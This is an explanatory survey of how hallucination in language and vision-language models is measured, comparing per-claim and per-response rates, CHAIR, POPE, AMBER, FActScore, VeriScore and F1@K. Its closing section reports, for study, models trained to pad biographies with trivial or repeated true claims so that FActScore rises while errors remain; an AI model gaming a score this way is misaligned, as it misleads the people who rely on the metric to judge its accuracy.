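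The fixed sample also hides how many errors a reader sees. Fan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the legal questions at low and high reasoning effort, which control how long the model works before it answers. The hallucination rate was 46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high, a difference that could easily be chance. But more replies had fewer than five claims at low effort, so the sample contained 1,184 claims, compared with 1,454 at high effort. About 547 of the claims were hallucinated at low effort and 651 at high. High effort is therefore marginally better per claim but clearly worse in errors per reply. The cap of five claims probably understates the difference in errors per reply, since high-effort replies may have contained well over five.

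On a benchmark this hard, the per-response rate would be nearly useless for separating models, while the per-claim rate still works well. With web search, 33.0% of Opus 4.5's legal claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's were hallucinated. If errors were independent, a five-claim reply would contain at least one hallucination 87% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5.2-thinking. On the research questions without search, even the best model hallucinated 75% of its claims, so practically every reply would fail. The per-response rate separates models well when errors are rare.

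The benchmark's published average gives the four subjects equal weight. Separating its per-claim part from its per-response part produces some odd results:

| Model | Mean of the three per-claim rates | Programming, per response | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 45.7% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 77.5% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
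| DeepSeek-Chat | 78.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |

Opus's hallucination rate is 15 points lower than GPT-5.2-thinking's on claims but 13 points higher on programming responses. DeepSeek-Reasoner has a lower rate than DeepSeek-Chat in all three subjects counted by claim, but its average is higher because of programming.

Neither pair proves that the unit reverses rankings, because the unit and the subject change together and one model may simply be better at programming. Testing this would require counting individual function calls and imports in the programming replies, or grading each legal reply as a whole. The DeepSeek pair does show that the headline ranking can depend on averaging two kinds of percentage as though they were the same. Fan and colleagues sensibly treat those two models as having no meaningful difference.

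### When every attempt has to be right

A tester can also extend the all-or-nothing rule beyond a single response. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest measure, *family pass⁴*, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and variants. A looser measure, *family pass@4*, gives credit for succeeding at least once.

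The top five models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right. All five scored 100% on the looser measure, but on the strict one they ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, a spread of about twelve points instead of two. Independent errors would have a similar effect. A model that gets 96% of single answers right would get four in a row right 85% of the time, and a model that gets 98% right would do so 92% of the time.

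The strict measure therefore breaks a tie rather than reversing a ranking. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Further down, the two measures are almost unrelated. One model solved 98.5% or more of the families at least once but only 18.6% consistently. The strict score is much more informative for someone who wants to run a task thousands of times without supervision.

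Few of these failures are factual hallucinations. Kelly and colleagues report that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, and the test also covers arithmetic and following instructions. They kept only questions that at least one of five models in a calibration panel had answered wrong. The test is better evidence of how a counting rule magnifies small differences between models than of which model invents the fewest facts.

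### A study where the definition hardly mattered

The strongest evidence against worrying about any of this comes from Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*. They gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked who wrote them. For each reply they counted the matching names $M$, the invented names $H$ and the real authors the model missed, $U$. They then calculated three hallucination rates:

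$$HR_1=1-\frac{M}{\max(M+H,\;M+U)}\qquad HR_2=\frac{H+U}{M+H+U}$$

$$HR_3=\frac{2HU}{(M+H)U+(M+U)H}$$

The first measure divides by the number of names on the longer list, whether that is the model's or the true one. The second divides by the number of distinct names on the two lists combined. The third is high only when a reply both invents names and misses real ones. All three measures rank the eight academic fields in the same order, and across individual papers they correlate at 0.98 or above.

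That is good evidence that the study's main finding, that models do worse on rarely cited papers, doesn't depend on the formula. It is weaker evidence about the unit of counting, because all three rates score each reply separately and then average the scores. None counts errors by word or pools names across replies. The set-up also removes most of the reasons different units would give different results. The models had to list names and could not say "I don't know", and the length of their lists tended to follow the true number of authors. The share of names that were invented and the share of authors that were missed differed by only 0.007 on average.

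Even so, one pair of models changes places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a lower average than DeepSeek-R1 on the first two rates (0.83 against 0.85, and 0.85 against 0.87), but DeepSeek-R1 is lower on the third (0.80 against 0.81). Zhong and colleagues describe the comparison between models as stable. GPT-4o does stay last, but first place changes. Because the figures are rounded to two decimals, the gap on the third rate could be very small, and the swap is a poor reason to choose one model over the other.

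The third rate could produce such a swap because it can be zero even when a reply includes invented authors. If a reply names all three real authors and adds five invented ones, the first two rates are both 0.625, but the third is zero because the model missed no real authors.

The study also contains a complete reversal, between groups of papers instead of models. Zhong and colleagues report how many names the models gave for papers with different numbers of authors, averaged over the three models:

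| True number of authors | Names given | Names invented | Share invented (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 92% |
| 2–3 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 88% |
| 4–5 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 87% |
| 6–10 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 85% |
| 11 or more | 10.0 | 7.0 | 70% |

Single-author papers have the fewest invented names per reply and papers with large teams have the most, but the order reverses when errors are measured as the share of names that are invented. Such a reversal requires a large difference in length. The lists for the largest teams are four times as long as those for single authors, whereas o3's answers contained only 13% more claims than GPT-4o's.

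## What changes when the unit is an object in an image?

CHAIR, the usual measure of hallucination in image captions, has had two forms since Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The object-level rate is the share of the objects mentioned in captions that are missing from the image. The caption-level rate is the share of captions that mention at least one such object:

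$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The per-claim and per-response error rates also work for images, with objects counted instead of claims. Many papers report both rates, so there are plenty of published figures to compare.

In an example from the 2018 paper, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph has no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its object-level rate is 33% and its caption-level rate is 100%. Another model mentioned only the woman and the phone, and scored zero on both.

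CHAIR's software looks for 80 types of everyday object that annotators labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs. It accepts synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, but it ignores everything else, including trees and towers. In the earlier reply about the Eiffel Tower, the software would count only the nonexistent bicycle, so the object-level rate would be 100% instead of 33%.

Matching words can also go wrong. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct often describes things as orange, and that CHAIR counts the colour as a hallucinated fruit. The researchers left "orange" out of their main results.

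The *s* in CHAIR<sub>s</sub> stands for "sentence", because captions in 2018 were single sentences of about nine words. Vision-language models (language models that also accept images) often write several sentences. Papers now usually count the whole caption as one unit but keep the old name. If one sentence in a five-sentence caption mentions an object that isn't in the image, the rate is 20% by sentence and 100% by caption.

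### Longer captions raise both rates

Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious link between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate, perhaps because all the captions were short. Later experiments varied how many tokens the same model could write. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2023 that many of these papers still use. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested the related LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

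| Model | Token limit | Object-level rate | Caption-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 64 | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80 | 13.8% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 128 | 17.9% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 64 | 4.6% | 11.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 128 | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 512 | 7.5% | 30.0% |

The caption-level rate should rise with length, like any per-response rate. The object-level rate also rises, because objects mentioned late in a caption are less reliable than early ones. LLaVA-1.5's captions averaged 49.5 words at the lowest limit and 84.2 at the highest. If it named objects at a steady rate per word, about 28% of the objects in the extra 35 words were hallucinations, compared with 11% in the first 50. This resembles the facts exhaustion in GPT-4o's biographies. LLaVA-1.5 seems to describe what is plainly visible and then name other things the scene might contain.

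A small change of prompt can have the same effect. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) asked five models to "Generate a short caption of the image" and then to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The two requests mean nearly the same thing, but four of the five models wrote much more in reply to the second. Each cell below gives the result for the first prompt, then the second.

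| Model | Average length | Object-level rate | Caption-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 → 98.5 | 14.8% → 30.2% | 25.4% → 76.8% |
| LLaVA | 64.3 → 90.7 | 10.5% → 18.8% | 32.7% → 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 → 45.7 | 11.1% → 18.2% | 15.0% → 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 → 116.2 | 6.7% → 9.2% | 9.5% → 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 → 7.5 | 2.6% → 2.5% | 3.7% → 3.4% |

On the first prompt, LLaVA hallucinates a smaller share of the objects it mentions than mPLUG-Owl does, but a larger share of its captions contain a hallucinated object because they are nearly twice as long. On the second prompt, mPLUG-Owl writes slightly more than LLaVA and does worse on both measures. The order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT by object also reverses between the two prompts. InstructBLIP has the lowest rates throughout, but its captions are so short that they are poor evidence of how it would do when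 describing a full scene.

### Methods that change places

Recent papers mostly compare techniques for reducing hallucination in a single model. Alvi and colleagues tested several on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including their own, EGDR, which adjusts the model's internal state more readily when the next word is uncertain.

| Technique | Object-level rate | Caption-level rate | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
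| None | 15.3% | 53.0% | 96.1 |
| AGLA | 13.9% | 50.5% | 95.0 |
| VTI | 15.6% | 36.0% | 78.3 |
| EGDR | 13.6% | 29.0% | 87.6 |

VTI's hallucination rate is 14.5 points lower than AGLA's when counted by caption, but 1.7 points higher when counted by object. Alvi and colleagues point to VTI's shorter captions and note that a model can lower its caption-level rate by describing less.

Length explains only part of this. If VTI names objects at the usual rate per word, it makes about 17% fewer false mentions per caption than the unmodified model. But the share of captions with a false mention is 32% lower. So either VTI also names fewer objects per word, or its errors are concentrated in fewer captions.

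Papers also disagree on VTI's object-level rate. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports almost the same caption-level rate for VTI, 35.8%, and almost the same rates for an unmodified model, but puts VTI's object-level rate at 11.1%. On those figures, VTI improves on the unmodified model at both levels. The paper's own technique has a caption-level rate of 30.8%, five points lower than VTI's, and an object-level rate of 11.4%, which is 0.3 points higher and close enough to call a tie.

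The token limit can also change which technique does better. In results from *ONLY* (2025) for LLaVA-1.5, a technique called M3ID has lower caption-level and object-level hallucination rates than another, HALC, at 64 tokens, but higher rates at 128. At 128 tokens, M3ID also has a higher caption-level rate than the unmodified model, 56.6% against 55.0%, though its object-level rate is slightly lower.

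Even the newest papers differ on the token limit at which their gains are largest. *VIGOR* (2026), which changes the order in which a different type of language model fills in words, reports its largest improvements at 64 tokens and smaller ones at 512. EGDR's advantage over a simpler version of itself grows from 0.5 points per caption at 64 tokens to 3 points at 512. Testing at a single limit would therefore favour one technique or the other.

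### Counting the objects a caption leaves out

Neither form of CHAIR penalises a caption for omitting something. Rohrbach and colleagues recognised this and called for measures that include missed objects. They also cited research in which visually impaired people differed on whether they wanted complete or correct captions.

AMBER, a benchmark that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *AMBER*, added such a measure. It has 1,004 images annotated with 337 types of object, and it reports *coverage*, the share of an image's annotated objects that the model mentions. Three of the nine models in the original results show why this matters:

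| Model | Object-level rate | Response-level rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| CogVLM | 5.6% | 23.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |

GPT-4V has the lowest error rate by object and the highest coverage, but more of its responses contain a hallucination than Qwen-VL's do. On these averages, for an image with ten annotated objects, GPT-4V would name about 6.7 real objects and 0.32 false ones, while Qwen-VL would name about 4.9 real objects and 0.29 false ones. GPT-4V is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks missing an object is more than about 2% as bad as inventing one.

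CogVLM would name 5.7 real objects and 0.34 false ones, so GPT-4V does slightly better on both. GPT-4V's response-level rate is apparently higher because its errors are spread over more responses. These estimates are rough because AMBER averages the rates of individual responses. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that CHAIR on COCO images pools objects across responses instead.

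Oddly, Wang and colleagues ranked the models by an overall AMBER Score that leaves out coverage. The score averages object-level accuracy with performance on a set of yes-or-no questions. A model could earn almost full marks for object-level accuracy by naming one obvious object in each picture.

More recent papers often report *recall*, which is the same as coverage, beside CHAIR. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two models and for its own technique, DAC. Its figures are also enough to calculate F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is one minus the object-level rate.

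| Model | Object-level rate | Caption-level rate | Recall | F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.3% | 6.8% | 53.4% | 68% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with DAC | 7.3% | 28.2% | 72.0% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13.3% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 84% |

Qwen-VL-Chat ranks best on both hallucination rates and plain LLaVA-1.5 ranks worst, but F1 completely reverses the order. Qwen-VL-Chat's captions left out nearly half of the objects in the pictures. Their average length was 17.6, compared with 99.7 for LLaVA-1.5.

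F1 isn't neutral, because it weights recall and precision equally. For every 100 real objects in the images, DAC removes about 6.7 false objects from the captions but also loses 8.6 real ones. Plain LLaVA-1.5 is better only if missing an object is more than about 78% as bad as inventing one. That threshold is far higher than the 2% for GPT-4V, and many readers would choose DAC.

### Three ways to control for length

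Yu and colleagues also tested whether DAC merely shortens captions, by counting hallucinated objects per 100 tokens. The rate across all captions combined fell from 1.12 to 0.58, while the average of the rates for individual captions fell less, from 1.03 to 0.66. DAC therefore does more than cut text, but we can't tell from these rates whether the objects dropped from the captions mattered.

A second approach is to give every model the same token limit. Sandhu and colleagues did this when testing their own technique, which trains part of LLaVA-1.5 to prefer COCO's short human-written captions. With a limit of 128 tokens, the technique lowered the caption-level rate from 51.3% to 21.5%. But a limit shortens only the captions that would otherwise exceed it, so the models' caption lengths still differed. The retrained model averaged 43.7 words, compared with 84.2 for the original.

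The same results allow a fairer comparison, between captions of similar length. The original model's captions averaged 49.5 words at the 64-token limit, close to the retrained model's 43.7 at 128 tokens. The original model's caption-level rate at 64 tokens was 28.0%, which shrinks the gap from about 30 points to 6.5. Most of the improvement at 128 tokens therefore disappears. Sandhu and colleagues call a fully length-matched test the most important missing control. Recall also fell in their main comparison, from 78% to 70%.

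Cutting finished captions to the same length is a stricter test. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) rescored each caption on its first 64 tokens alone. Its technique still had a substantially lower caption-level hallucination rate on all four models, and F1 was no worse. But this test ignores the later text, where hallucinations are most common.

Matching models on recall is probably the best control for a reader who wants information, because the captions being compared then mention about the same number of real objects. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) argues for keeping recall near that of the unmodified model. One technique in its results, VDD-None, raises the caption-level hallucination rate from 47.8% to 56.8% but also raises recall from 78.9% to 81.8%, a gain that the hallucination rate alone would not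 show.

### Asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on caption length. Their benchmark, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" It uses 500 images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the image. The last set is usually the hardest, because a model may answer "yes" to a question about a fork when the image shows a plate but no fork.

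POPE removes the reward for brevity, but a model that always answers "yes" still gets half the questions right and earns an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question, so it rarely recognized that an object was absent. Yet its caption-level hallucination rate on the "short caption" prompt was less than half of LLaVA's.

Li and colleagues offered LLaVA's results as evidence that POPE is stable. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, while its object-level CHAIR rate ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four caption prompts. This is weak evidence, because LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in the main test, and a model that answers "yes" that often will score about 67% however the question is worded.

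AMBER corrects for this by calculating F1 for "no" answers. A version of LLaVA rejected only 4.4% of the absent objects in AMBER's existence questions, for an F1 of 8.4%.

Yes-or-no questions also miss changes that matter in longer text. EGDR has a caption-level rate of 29%, compared with 32% for its simpler version, but their POPE scores are within 0.02 points of each other. Alvi and colleagues expected this because their technique needs several words of output before it can act. A good POPE score shows that a model can recognise objects when asked, but not that it can describe a scene without inventing any.

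### Newer models and claim-based scores

CHAIR's list of 80 objects is a poor fit for models that answer all kinds of questions about pictures. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) built UniHall, a benchmark of 2,170 image-question pairs that covers invented objects, misleading instructions and false background knowledge. They tested models including several from the GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3-VL families.

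UniHall marks each response as a pass or fail. It also splits the response into claims and calculates the share that are unsupported or contradicted. UniHall reports that the pass-or-fail rate can penalise Gemini for its long answers. The claim-based rates suggest that Gemini is not substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT. The caption studies found the same pattern in much weaker models, although UniHall's comparison covers more than objects.

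Under pass-or-fail scoring, Qwen3-VL-8B fails slightly more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (32.7% against 29.8%). The gap is two percentage points on the object questions alone. The researchers suggest that training for stronger reasoning can make a model less accurate about what is in the picture, but such small differences between two models can't establish the cause.

### The man on the bench

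The Eiffel Tower photograph included a man asleep on a bench, whom the model never mentioned. The measures treat that omission very differently:

| Measure | What happens when the caption omits the man |
|---|---|
| CHAIR, either form | Nothing |
| Hallucinated objects per 100 tokens | Nothing |
| UniHall's claim-based rates | Nothing |
| Recall or F1 beside CHAIR | The score falls |
| AMBER | Coverage falls, but the overall AMBER Score does not |
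| POPE | Nothing, but the tester may ask about him directly |

Under CHAIR, even a caption that names no objects counts as free of hallucination. *KVSmooth* (2026) describes a variant of CHAIR in the Object HalBench benchmark that removes such captions from the denominator, so a model can't improve its rate by writing "a lovely afternoon scene". It also describes OPOPE, a version of POPE that checks whether an existing caption mentions the chosen objects instead of asking the model about them. Under OPOPE, leaving out the man counts as answering "no" to a question about him, if the tester happened to choose him.

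## How much does a claim count depend on the way the text is split?

To calculate a per-claim error rate, a tester first has to split the text into claims. A second language model usually does this, and two splitters can produce very different lists from the same text. *Peerify* (2026) compared five splitters on peer reviews of scientific papers and reported 739 claims from one and 2,464 from another.

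### From a long answer to a score

Most current claim-based scores descend from three methods. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the percentage of an answer's facts that a chosen source supports. The paper tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with web search to cover other topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed for answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or fiction.

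| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Each sentence into short, single facts | Almost the same prompt as FActScore | Each sentence into events or states, keeping details such as time and place |
| Make each claim self-contained | No | A model rewrites vague references | The splitter sees the neighbouring sentences |
| Drop what can't be checked | No | A model drops claims it judges irrelevant | The splitter skips opinion, advice and fiction |
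| Retrieve evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google searches for each claim | One Google search per claim, up to ten results |
| Judge | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not |
| Combine | Average precision, leaving out refusals | F1@K | Average F1@K |

The second step matters because "His notable film credits include The Game" is useless as a web search without the person's name. FActScore can leave the pronoun in because it compares each biography with one Wikipedia article about a known person.

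A filter meant to drop irrelevant claims can also drop relevant ones. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's filter on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. FActScore's human annotators also labelled some facts irrelevant, and the published scores count these as unsupported. PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% if Min and colleagues had left the irrelevant facts out of the total.

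Song and colleagues report that human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. But they had told the raters to favour lists with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, and they ran SAFE without its relevance filter. The result therefore shows little more than that VeriScore works as intended.

VeriScore's "unsupported" label also covers much more than false claims, because it includes both contradicted and inconclusive ones. When people compared 320 claims with search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. For example, VeriScore rejected a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. So the error rate partly measures how easy a model's claims are to look up.

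FActScore measures only precision, and Min and colleagues warn that a model can score higher by writing fewer facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found that training models on FActScore-based rewards consistently sacrificed recall for precision. The software does penalize short answers. By default, the penalty applies to answers with fewer than 10 facts, or about two sentences, according to PyPI's *FActScore* page. A release note on Safety CLI likens it to the penalty in BLEU, an older score for machine translation. With 10 facts as the target length, BLEU's formula would multiply the precision of an answer with $n<10$ facts by $e^{1-10/n}$.

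The penalty would lower the score of Model A from the earlier example, which made five claims with 96% precision, to 35%. It does not apply from 10 facts upward, so a model gains nothing by writing 50. According to the package page, the penalty usually doesn't change the rankings.

### Precision, recall at K and F1@K

SAFE charges for brevity in a different way, which VeriScore adopted. If an answer makes $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, then:

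$$P=\frac{S}{T}\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision and $R_K$ is recall at $K$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Few open-ended questions have a list of the facts an answer should contain, so $K$ is a substitute for one. F1@K combines $P$ and $R_K$ the same way F1 does for image captions, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero.

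As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the formula reduces to:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{K+T}$$

Once $S$ exceeds $K$, recall stays at 1 and the score becomes $2S/(S+T)$, which depends only on precision.

Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long one makes 40, of which 28 are supported.

| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90% | 18/20 = 90% | 18/40 = 45% |
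| Long answer | 70% | 56/68 = 82% | 56/70 = 80% |

The short answer wins at $K=10$ and loses badly at $K=30$. The long answer takes the lead at $K=12$.

The ranking of real models can change in the same way. The package page lists Alpaca 65B at 17.1 facts per biography and 55.6% precision, and Vicuna 13B at 50.9 facts and 46.6%. If we treat each model's averages as a single answer, Alpaca leads at any $K$ up to 12 and Vicuna leads from 13 onwards. Song and colleagues used $K=26$ for biographies, which would give Vicuna about 62% and Alpaca 44%. Vicuna also declined 23% of the prompts, but if each refusal scored zero, it would still lead slightly, with 47% to Alpaca's 44%.

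Researchers have to choose $K$, because the question does not determine it. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims per answer across all the tested models, which ranged from 11 for ordinary chatbot requests to 32 for LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts. Adding a few models that give long answers would raise $K$ and could lower the score of a model whose answers had not changed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower and so penalizes short answers less. The choice of $K$ changed results more than any of the five training methods compared in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026).

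F1@K also rewards some bad guesses. Below $K$, adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being supported raises the score, on average, when:

$$\frac{2(S+q)}{K+T+1}>\frac{2S}{K+T}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{S}{K+T}$$

Adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer at $K=30$, that threshold is 22.5%, so even claims with a 25% chance of being supported would help. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, another claim helps only if it is about as reliable as the existing ones.

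### One sentence, split finely and coarsely

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates how splitters differ with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps this as one claim. RefChecker, which splits text into subject-relation-object triples, makes three: France has a population of 64.5 million, this population of 64.5 million dates from 2026, and this population of 64.5 million excludes overseas departments. TriQua also counts three units, but it stores the population as the main statement and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate details.

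Suppose the answer also correctly states that France is in Europe, which adds one claim under each method. The error rate then depends on both the splitting method and where the mistake is.

| Mistake | VeriScore (2 claims) | RefChecker (4 triples) | TriQua (4 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year is wrong | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the population figure is wrong | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Finer splitting halves the error rate in one case and raises it by half in the other. The rise occurs because RefChecker repeats the wrong figure in three triples, assuming a strict checker that rejects any triple containing it. The per-response error rate is much steadier because the answer contains an error under every splitting method.

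Overlapping claims can also make a mistake count for less. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a sentence about Longwood House into four claims: it is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best such museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If only the last is unsupported, the error rate is 25%, compared with 100% if the whole sentence is counted as one claim.

Keeping claims whole can also cause errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a checker can pass a three-part claim because strong evidence for two parts outweighs a contradiction of the third. Coarse splitting can therefore make a model look better or worse, depending on how careful the checker is.

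Some testers don't split sentences at all. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) labels whole sentences from research reports, and a sentence fails if any part of it does. This avoids splitting errors but makes long sentences more likely to fail. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

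### Rankings survive a new splitter better than scores do

The best test of the splitter's effect keeps the answers fixed and changes only the splitter. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) split 12 models' biographies of 500 people in seven ways and calculated FActScores with the same checker each time. The last column below shows how many of the 66 pairs of models change order compared with FActScore's own splitter.

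| Splitter | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Alpaca 65B | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% | 42.8% | 2 |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 33.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% | 45.0% | 0 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% | 46.9% | – |
| Chen and colleagues' prompt | 32.9 | 34.9% | 56.1% | 52.1% | 47.0% | 0 |
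| PredPatt | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% | 36.5% | 3 |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 33.9 | 35.3% | 54.9% | 52.2% | 47.3% | 1 |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 0 |

GPT-4 ranks first and ChatGPT second with six of the seven splitters. The coarsest and finest splitters give the same average score, 33.0%, although the finest produces more than twice as many claims. Finer splitting increases supported and unsupported claims by similar proportions, so the ratio changes little. But the number of unsupported claims per GPT-4 biography rises from roughly 16 with the coarsest splitter to 38 with the finest, so any report of errors per response has to name the splitter.

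F1@K is affected in the same way unless $K$ changes too. If a finer splitter turned the short answer's 10 claims into 20, with 18 supported, precision would stay at 90% but F1@30 would rise from 45% to 72%.

PredPatt is the exception, and it shows how a bad splitter can distort a ranking. It uses a sentence's grammar to extract fragments, which a language model turns into full sentences such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". About 17% of the claims it drew from GPT-4's biographies did not follow from what GPT-4 had written, against 6% for Alpaca 65B, so GPT-4 lost more points for the splitter's mistakes. When Wanner and colleagues removed such claims, GPT-4 rose from third to second, behind ChatGPT.

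Today's splitters seem to add far fewer claims that the original text doesn't make. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found only one that misstated the original answer. Another 13 made no sense without their context. The bigger problem now is probably disagreement about how finely to split the text.

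It is hard to say which splitter is correct. Wanner and colleagues favour the one that produces the most claims that follow from the original sentence, provided the claims look small and complete on inspection. Without that inspection, the Longwood House list would score well on their measure. Liu and colleagues compared VeriScore, RefChecker and TriQua with human scores for 157 biographies. Across five underlying models, all three had correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 with the human scores and were off by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. TriQua had the smallest average error with every model, but the human scores came from counting small facts, which may favour splitters that produce smaller claims.

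The model that checks the claims can matter more than the one that splits them. *MedSNIP* (2026) paired six splitters with six checkers to test whether longer snippets of medical text worked better than experts' single-fact claims. All the significant gains came with GPT-5.4 as the checker, and all the significant losses came with Llama 3.3 70B. The FActScore package offers two checkers, and switching between them lowers GPT-4's score from 73.1% to 59.9%. The switch also changes the order of 3 of the 66 pairs of models, as many as splitting with PredPatt does, and puts ChatGPT half a point ahead of GPT-4.

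So a ranking is more reliable than the percentages behind it, at least when the models are far apart. The 12 models in Wanner and colleagues' test ranged from about 14% to 56% under FActScore's splitter. The largest lead that disappeared when switching between language-model splitters was 3.3 points, so models separated by a point or two could easily change places.

### Padding an answer with obvious truths

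Rankings are much less robust when a model adds unnecessary claims. An answer with 6 supported claims out of 10 has 60% precision. Adding ten supported claims as trivial as "Biden is a human" would raise it to 80%, even though all four errors would remain.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one version of each of two models to write trivial statements about a person and another to repeat easy facts in different words. They compared the results with ordinary biographies from Mistral-7B-Instruct, before and after applying their own fix, Core.

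| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE precision | SAFE precision with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scores 28 points higher on FActScore when it states the obvious than Mistral does when it writes ordinary biographies. Repetition doesn't raise GPT-2's score, perhaps because it only helps when the model has a correct fact to repeat.

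F1@K does not solve the problem either. An answer that restated one true fact 26 times would score 100% at $K=26$ if the splitter kept every version. VeriScore's stricter extraction removes opinions and vague remarks, but not checkable claims such as "Adil Rami is a professional football player".

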